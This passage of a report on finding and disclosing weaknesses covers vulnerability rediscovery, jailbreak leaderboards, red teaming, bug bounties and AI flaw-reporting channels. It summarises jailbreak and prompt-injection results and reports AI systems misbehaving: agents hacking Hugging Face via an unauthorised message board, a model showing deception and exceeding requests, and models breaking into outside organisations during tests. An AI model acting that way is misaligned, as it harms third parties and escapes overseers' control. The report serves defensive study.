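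In the formula, RAND's figure corresponds to an *a* of about 0.06 per year, and the range from Herr, Schneier and Morris corresponds to 0.16 to 0.22. Their Android figure for 90 days corresponds to about 0.9, close to the 1 in the starting example. With RAND's rate and the same 90-day repair, the chance that the fix comes first would be about 96% instead of 52%. Whether 90 days seems a safe period for a repair therefore depends heavily on which study's estimate is used.

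The studies disagree mainly because they sampled different flaws. A group that collects secret exploits wants ones that will last, so it has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Many people are paid to report flaws in browsers and phones, and they often use similar tools and may look at the same new code. RAND's low figure is a better guide to obscure flaws that take great skill to find, while the higher figure is a better guide to flaws in popular products that people search constantly.

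Both figures probably understate how often people find the same flaw. RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone made it public, so it missed flaws that other attackers also knew about and kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris could count only the duplicates that companies had recorded, and once a company fixes a flaw, people mostly stop reporting it. The fixes may also explain why the Android share hardly grew after 90 days. But duplicates may instead come in bursts, as they would if several people tried the same new tool, and then the first weeks of a repair would be the most dangerous.

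Neither study covers searches with AI. If thousands of attackers and defenders use the same few models to search the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, and RAND's low figure would be a poor guide. This is a guess, but it is reason enough not to rely on a long embargo.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

A search by defenders is worth more if it uses up the flaws in a program. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla tested whether finding flaws depletes them, using data from ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities. The data did not support a substantial improvement in software quality, and were consistent with people finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for a long time. Without such an improvement, Rescorla saw no reason to believe that disclosing vulnerabilities reduces the total cost of intrusions.

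Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers check its code unusually carefully, and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. People reported fewer of the flaws that had been there from the start over time, but the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. They made up 62% of all the flaws reported, and later code introduced the rest.

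These results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla found no clear decline, but the data were noisy and the analysis could have missed one. Ozment and Schechter had better data, but only on a single program that is probably a favourable case. Together the studies suggest that years of searching can reduce the number of flaws in old code, but developers keep adding new ones, so a program that changes quickly may never run low on flaws.

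The number of flaws in a program also affects how often attackers and defenders find the same one. If attackers find ten flaws a year in a program with 20 equally findable ones, they find any particular flaw at a rate of about 0.5 per year. If the program has 2,000, the rate is about 0.005. Frequent duplicates therefore suggest that fewer flaws remain, but they also mean that attackers are more likely to find a flaw during a slow repair. When duplicates are rare, that risk is lower, but each repair removes a smaller share of the flaws.

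AI could reduce the supply of flaws faster than human auditors have. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's cloud security business, expects that developers will eventually use AI to search for flaws as they write software, which would make new code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he foresees a dangerous period in which attackers use the same abilities on software that has not yet been hardened. Google has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells tools for that period, but the prediction fits the formula, in which a head start or a faster repair matters most when both sides speed up.

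### How soon attackers strike

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes a figure called time to exploit, the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the vulnerability. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before there was a patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean for 2025 at −7 days. Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

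An unsigned web page, *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), lists the figures in between as 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023 and −1 for 2024. It compares them with repair times from the security company Edgescan, which have stayed at roughly 48 to 76 days for serious flaws in web applications. The page treats Google's numbers as medians, but Kutscher describes the latest one as a mean. A few flaws that spies used for a year before anyone noticed could pull a mean below zero even if most attacks came after the patch.

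The average also leaves out every vulnerability that attackers never used, so it cannot serve as *a* in the formula. Even so, a drop of 70 days is too large to dismiss. When attacks start before a patch is released, installing it faster cannot stop the first ones, and defenders would have needed to find the flaw earlier. Quick installation still helps against attackers who work from a published patch.

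AI probably had little to do with the fall up to 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. By April 2026, deSouza reported that attackers were using language models to find vulnerabilities and build exploits, and that criminals were advertising such services on underground forums. In deSouza's view, the gap between disclosure and attack had already largely vanished, and the main worry was now how many exploits defenders would face at once.

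It is less clear which side AI helps more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on models released in July, says that in the company's tests GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI warned that this advantage for defenders may narrow as models get better at attacking. The company had a commercial interest in the first claim, which it uses to justify offering the models to the public.

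Early counts for 2026 are at least consistent with it. New CVE records have roughly doubled since 2025, while Google's monthly count of exploited vulnerabilities had risen by about two thirds by August. This could mean that defenders have gained more from AI than attackers, or that many of the new records describe flaws no attacker would bother to exploit. Attacks often come to light late, so Google's count for those months may still grow.

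### The supply of weaknesses in AI safeguards

Nobody has studied the rediscovery or depletion of jailbreaks over a decade, as researchers have for software flaws. The best substitute is to measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) did this for the nonprofit FAR.AI in the week of 13 July 2026, using the leading models of four companies. The researchers collected 67 known building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen.

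The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, as well as cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it got substantial help with at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of these five domains. They used the random trials to estimate what it would cost an attacker with their tools to find one. The lower bound for the two models that withstood the attacks comes from FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

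| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert trials | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost with Grok 4.5 was $24. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on that model in at least one domain. The comparison between the developers is convincing because all four models faced the same attacks and the differences are very large. The automatic scoring is also unlikely to explain these differences. People checked 600 answers and found that the scoring had missed 23.6% of the real successes but had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely to be too low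 than too high.

The dollar amounts are less reliable, because they are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. In the technical paper, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, whereas the launch statement describes the attack as drawing out harmful information in every domain. The expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

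Many of the 385 successful combinations against Grok 4.5 share the same building blocks, and the expert's attacks were strongest in the domains where random ones already worked. The combinations may therefore not be 385 separate flaws, and one improvement to the safeguards might stop dozens of them. In the expert trials, the previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none, so a developer can remove them from a whole domain. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

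Jailbreaks may still exist where the trials produced none. If 1,000 random trials produce no jailbreak, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean that up to 300,000 of 100 million combinations work. The trials also left out all methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues describe these methods as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

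Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably gets practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, but they argue that failing it shows the developer has not adopted publicly described defences that several competitors already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

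This is a sensible minimum because an attacker refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model largely determines how well the public is protected. A shared minimum would keep the searches that take the least effort from succeeding within minutes. It would do less against skilled attackers, and a developer could meet it by training against the published building blocks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which should limit this problem if the revisions continue.

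FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

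The same happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before release. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it heard about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer, because they cannot see the exact policy wording or how the safeguards classify each message, as the institute's testers could.

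FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the week after OpenAI published this. On 3 August, five days after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the most recent universal jailbreak of an advanced model had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the organisation evidently does not regard its zero result as proof of security. The article does not say when the jailbreak was discovered, and it may be one that the UK institute had already found. Either way, a skilled team found a jailbreak that FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations missed.

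Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, that the time skilled testers needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant than less capable ones, so Davies credited the improvement to engineering effort. The institute had nevertheless broken every system it tested.

Results from late 2026 in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, point the same way. In the company's public competition from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to misbehave and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Most of these successes were presumably much narrower than a universal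 jailbreak. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 300 attempts at GPT-6.1 Terra would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

With such a supply, *a* can be far higher than in the software examples. Suppose defenders have just found a jailbreak, and skilled attackers find the same one at an average rate of once a week. Defenders would finish a three-day repair before an attacker finds the jailbreak only 65% of the time, compared with 97% for a six-hour repair. A developer that runs its model on its own servers might manage six hours, at least for a new filter. A developer that releases open weights does not have that option, so searching for flaws before release matters far more.

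## Looking for weaknesses before and after release

An AI developer can search a model for weaknesses before anyone outside has access to it, and can cancel the release if it finds a serious one. The search has to continue after release, because users and attackers try things that nobody thought to test. Developers, governments, nonprofits and paid outsiders all take part, but they differ in how much of the system they can see and whether they see it early enough to affect a decision.

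### Threat models and attack catalogues

Searching for weaknesses takes the fewest resources when it is done before the model exists. In threat modelling, designers list who might attack a system, what those people would want and how they could get it. Designers can start from public catalogues of known attacks.

MITRE, which runs CVE, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS that sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, from gathering information to doing damage. Its case studies include the attacks on Proofpoint's and Cylance's products. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its list of common weaknesses in websites, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025)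 classifies attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge of the system.

Suppose a company is designing an assistant that reads email. Working through OWASP's list, the designers would ask which strangers' text the model will read and what it may do without the user's approval. They might decide that it should never forward files on its own, which limits the damage even if someone fools the model. This review requires no special access, and changing a plan takes far less work than changing a finished product. But the catalogues contain only weaknesses that somebody has already found, and the designers cannot learn from an entry on prompt injection which wording will work on their model.

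Even a careful security review can miss a way into a network. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review and had no deliberately planted route for an intruder. Both OpenAI models broke into the network.

### Developers' red teams

A red team plays the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified systems in the 1980s. Few people in AI had heard of the practice when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but within a year the hacking conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event up to then.

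A developer's own red team has the best access to a model. It can test unfinished versions and switch off safeguards one at a time to see which fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, and prompt injection. OpenAI also gave the model difficult hacking problems with bait it was supposed to leave alone, and simulated internal use of its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour.

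Developers often bring in outsiders at this stage. Before OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o, more than 100 external red teamers worked with successive versions over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshama AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The range of languages matters because most red teaming takes place only in English, as Majumdar and colleagues note.

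They mainly criticize AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it, including its users and insiders who might abuse it. They would start red teaming when someone first proposes the product, by asking whether it needs AI and what it must never do, and continue until the developer retires it. They add that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team that looks only for clever attacks may miss simple ones. They also argue that red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks the findings and checks the repairs.

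An internal team also works for a company that wants to launch its product, so its findings matter only if someone is willing to act on them. OpenAI acted on such findings in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October and expected to use in ChatGPT and Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the cancellation to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

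These are behavioural flaws, and testing for jailbreaks would probably have missed them. Stopping the release protected customers without anyone having to repair the model first. The delay was also short, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, on 17 November. Outsiders cannot tell how often a developer finds similar flaws and releases the model anyway. In this case, OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

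### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models from several developers. Government testers can draw on expertise in weapons and national security that few companies have, and they do not profit from a model's release. In 2025 both bodies worked under voluntary agreements, so the developers decided what the testers could see.

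*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two previously unknown vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers got past these protections by also hijacking the model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

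The case supports Majumdar and colleagues, because a team that examined only the model or only the software would probably have missed the combination. It is also one of the few AI cases with a known repair time. But the product was already public when CAISI found the flaws, so users had been exposed for a while.

In the same year, the UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards. OpenAI had given the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, the internal policies behind them, and versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests.

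Governments also test models without their safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy by disabling the models' cyber safeguards. The result indicates how much harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them. Both matter to a government, because a weak safeguard is a small problem if the model cannot hack.

Government testers usually have little time, and they may not see the final safeguards, as happened with GPT-5.5. They also cannot test every model from every developer, and a company that expects a bad result has little reason to volunteer for testing.

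### Independent evaluators

Nonprofits and academic groups can test any public model as ordinary customers, so they see what an attacker would see. The company can't stop them from publishing what they find, though it may close their accounts. They need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or read a system's internal records, and that permission may come with conditions.

To keep those conditions from undermining the work, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, has written a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce designed its own policy to be consistent with this, but makes an exception for privileged access, since a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following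 its usual practice. In such cases, Transluce promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

Such a standard lets evaluators refuse bad terms together, which is easier than refusing them alone. But it cannot make a developer give evaluators access. A company could also pick whichever qualified evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

An investigation in August 2026 is an example of privileged access. OpenAI's agents had carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two of them belong to the evaluation group METR and the third to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They state that, except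 where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement helps readers judge the report, and evaluators who search for vulnerabilities could easily include one too. Six days is short, though, for investigating events that took place over two and a half weeks.

### Bug bounties and public contests

A bug bounty draws on people developers would not have thought to hire. These people usually have only the same access as ordinary customers, and they choose what to examine partly based on what pays. OpenAI has changed its bug bounty terms considerably since it started its first programme.

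| Date | OpenAI programme | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Security bugs | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Security bugs | $100,000 |
| March 2026 | AI safety and abuse problems | $7,500 |
| November 2026 | Security bugs, with new bonuses | About $172,000 |

The first two amounts come from ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, and the third comes from Quinn at the news site DIGIT. The November figure, from Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, applies only to exceptional critical findings. The basic payment for these is still at most $100,000, and bonuses for a high-quality report and the finder's record with the programme make up the rest. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. For medium, high and critical findings, the midpoint of the payment range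 more than quadrupled on average.

OpenAI's bounty increase was overdue. Three researchers had used Anthropic's Claude models to find two flaws at OpenAI and combine them, which gave them access to employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent just under $3,000 on the AI and received $6,500, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). That left about $3,500 for their work, and a criminal would probably have paid far more for the same access. OpenAI is topping up bounties awarded in the 30 days before the November announcement, but this one was already in the news in September, before that period began.

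Bounties for weaknesses in the models themselves remain much smaller. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that OpenAI's first programme excluded model safety problems because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate programme for some of these problems, such as prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, with their own confidentiality terms.

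The programme counts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time, which is too strict. An attacker who can put the same hidden text in a thousand emails would still catch about a hundred people if it worked one time in ten. OpenAI needs some threshold to reproduce a report, but it could set a lower one and ask for more trials.

Open bounties also attract bad reports, and AI has made these easy to write. GitHub, the code-hosting service, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A company that limits a scheme to selected people has fewer reports to read, but it may miss a good finding from a newcomer. OpenAI's bonus for reliable demonstrations is a less restrictive approach, because it rewards finders for doing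 some of the checking.

Contests deal with this problem by having everyone attack the same targets under the same scoring. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Participants do not know which model they are attacking, so a developer could enter a model before releasing it. The 1,179 people who succeeded in the November contest averaged 133 successful attacks each, so many of these attacks are probably variations on the same trick. Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests to test later models, so attacks from a single contest can help find weaknesses for some time.

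### Automated search

AI can search for weaknesses around the clock and try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 is the largest described so far. The company also runs what it calls a Defense Factory, in which engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in its software and to test fixes. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced plans for another internal security sprint, an intensive search for weaknesses in its own systems. Researchers from the security firm Cathedral will join OpenAI's staff in using the company's models to challenge its defences.

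Automated search works best when a program can check whether an attack has succeeded, such as whether an intruder has read a secret file. A chatbot's answer about a dangerous chemical is harder to score, and a search that relies on a poor judge will miss real weaknesses and pursue false ones. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's automated search had missed, so people with good access remain useful.

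Using capable AI to look for weaknesses can also do harm. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the models broke into three outside organisations, and that the company found the incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Anyone who tests a model's hacking ability therefore needs to isolate the test from the internet, or at least monitor it while it runs.

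The clearest case of an automated search changing a decision in time comes from cryptography. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. NIST was considering HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, as a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

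Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to patch. If NIST had already adopted it, companies might have spent years replacing it in their products.

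### Could AI models face an open competition?

HAWK failed before it could cause harm because of how NIST chooses cryptographic standards. NIST publishes its requirements and invites designs from anyone. Designers must publish a full specification and working code, and estimate how much work an attack would take. For several years, anyone may then try to break the candidates. NIST eliminates designs in rounds and standardizes only some of the survivors. Breaking a candidate makes a cryptographer's reputation, and rival designers have an interest in trying.

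These competitions have caught serious weaknesses late in the process. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in an earlier NIST competition, with an attack that took a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate in that competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had been open to public testing for more than four years, so a shorter competition might have approved them.

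AI models are much harder to treat this way. Cryptographers can define a break exactly, whereas people disagree about how much help from a chatbot is too much. NIST can drop one design and keep its rivals, but an AI developer that drops its only new model loses its investment. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks of each other, so any model entered in a competition lasting several years would be outdated before it ended. Publishing a model's weights for inspection would be even riskier, since nobody could take them back if the model turned out to be dangerous.

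A rule against releasing any model whose safeguards testers can break would block nearly all current models, because skilled testers keep finding universal jailbreaks. The rule would need a threshold, such as a minimum level of effort for an attacker to succeed. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards is an early attempt to set one.

It would be more practical to hold the competition for safeguards. A developer could publish the design of a new safety classifier and use it on a model already on sale. A neutral body could then pay people to attack the classifier for a few months before the developer relies on it for a more dangerous model. The same design might protect several generations of models, so a competition would have time to finish. Attackers would learn something from the published design, but cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works. A safeguard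 that depends on secrecy may fail as soon as someone leaks its design.

### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find weaknesses in a system does not show that it has none. For example, experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack on it. The usual reply is that searching is still useful, because a weakness that is hard for testers to find should also be hard for attackers to find.

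Suppose testers would find weaknesses at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *n* hours is exp(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *r* is 3/*n*. So if they find nothing in *n* hours, it is reasonable to assume that someone with the same skills and methods would need at least *n*/3 hours on average to find a weakness.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's safety classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. By the calculation above, a similar attacker would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and let the public attack it for a week in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels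 of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result fits the estimate, although the system had changed. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in all, or about $15 for each hour of searching, a very low rate for skilled work.

A thousand-hour search would deter most people acting alone, but it protects much less against a crowd. If a thousand people each tried for one hour, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. That person could then post the jailbreak online for everyone else to use. A developer that has made jailbreaks hard to find still has to watch for ones that people share after release.

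The estimate also fails when attackers get better methods. The hours cryptographers had spent on HAWK were little help in predicting how long it would withstand an AI model that could do mathematical research. Developers therefore need to search for weaknesses again whenever a much stronger model becomes available to attackers, even if their product has not changed.

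## Getting a flaw report to someone who can act on it

An outsider who finds a weakness in an AI model usually cannot repair it and has to tell someone who can. Every day a report sits in the wrong inbox delays the repair. If attackers find the same jailbreak at an average rate of once a week, as in the earlier example, they have a 63% chance of finding it during a seven-day wait.

### What stands in a finder's way

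People who find flaws often do not know where to report them. Many AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they were less likely than security experts to know about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, three to security organisations, and five to databases and other bodies that collect reports about any company's AI. The companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd run reporting programmes for others.

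| Reporting system | Whose AI it covers | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
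| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
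| AIAAIC, a repository of AI controversies | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 29 | No |

The survey identified five design problems: channels that are hard to find and understand, unclear scope, missing details, little sharing between recipients, and a lack of guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

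Scope can be confusing even within one company. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program, and OpenAI has more than one reporting form that may cover the same problem.

To find out which details matter in a flaw report, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Finders wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough information to reproduce the problem. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people also reach it through other companies' products. To reproduce a flaw, Anthropic needs to know which of these the finder used, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google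 forms include that question.

Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports or coordinating a response, and nine offer a route to publication. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

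Reporting some flaws could also get the finder into legal trouble. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, for example, keeping such an image or submitting it as evidence may be a crime. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and companies have changed some of their reporting channels since the survey. For example, OpenAI opened its bounty for AI safety problems in March 2026. But a new programme at one company does little to help someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies.

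### What AI companies agree to accept

A finder who reaches the right company may still learn that it does not want the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 offered little more than a contact address.

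Only 48 companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. The companies that supply the underlying models did better than the rest. Of these, 8% had no channel for reporting flaws, and 48% mentioned AI. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The policies that mention AI treat different problems very differently. The table shows how often they accept or exclude some of the main ones.

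| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to hear about flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data, and less willing to hear about flaws whose victims may be strangers, such as a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. The most common reasons they gave for excluding a problem were that the finder had not shown a real security impact and that the model was behaving as expected. Other reasons were that the problem could not be reproduced reliably, carried little risk, or had no direct fix.

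The excluded problems make up a large share of the harm that reaches the news. Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, and 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. About 5% of the companies accepted reports of these problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably misses many technical attacks that companies fixed quietly. Still, a company that refuses reports of the excluded problems gives up one way to learn about harms before the press covers them.

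A company whose policy leaves out AI may still accept a report about it. The code editor Cursor has fixed prompt injections although its policy did not mention them, and only seven companies explicitly refused all reports about AI. The counts also date from 2025, when companies were revising their policies often. But finders cannot rely on an unwritten practice. They also cannot easily tell how long to wait for an answer, since only 31% of the policies that do not mention AI address response times, compared with 65% of those that do mention it.

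### Appeals and safe harbour

When a software company rejects a valid report, the finder's usual recourse is to publish it. This works less well for AI. Publishing a jailbreak may help attackers, and a claim of bias may rest on a few unrepresentative answers that make a sound model look biased. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose coordinated flaw disclosure, which adds an independent panel to hear appeals.

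Their process starts with a model card, a document in which the developer states the system's purpose, how well it should perform and which weaknesses the developer does not plan to fix. Suppose the developer of an image generator promises in the card that it will show each profession with the same demographic mix as the US workforce. A user who thinks it shows too few female surgeons would submit the prompts and the resulting images, and explain which promise the images break.

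The developer first checks whether the images support the claim, then whether the claim falls within the card's scope. It may reject the report or ask for a larger sample. The user can appeal a rejection to the panel, which may examine confidential data the developer does not want to show the user. If the panel sides with the user, the developer must start working on the problem. Cattell and colleagues would also keep the user's examples and rerun them on later versions, because a flaw that one version fixes may return in the next.

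Cattell and colleagues partly make up for vague cards with a "common use" clause, which brings any use that becomes widespread into the card's scope, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify how widespread the use must be, but the threshold could be a percentage of users, for example.

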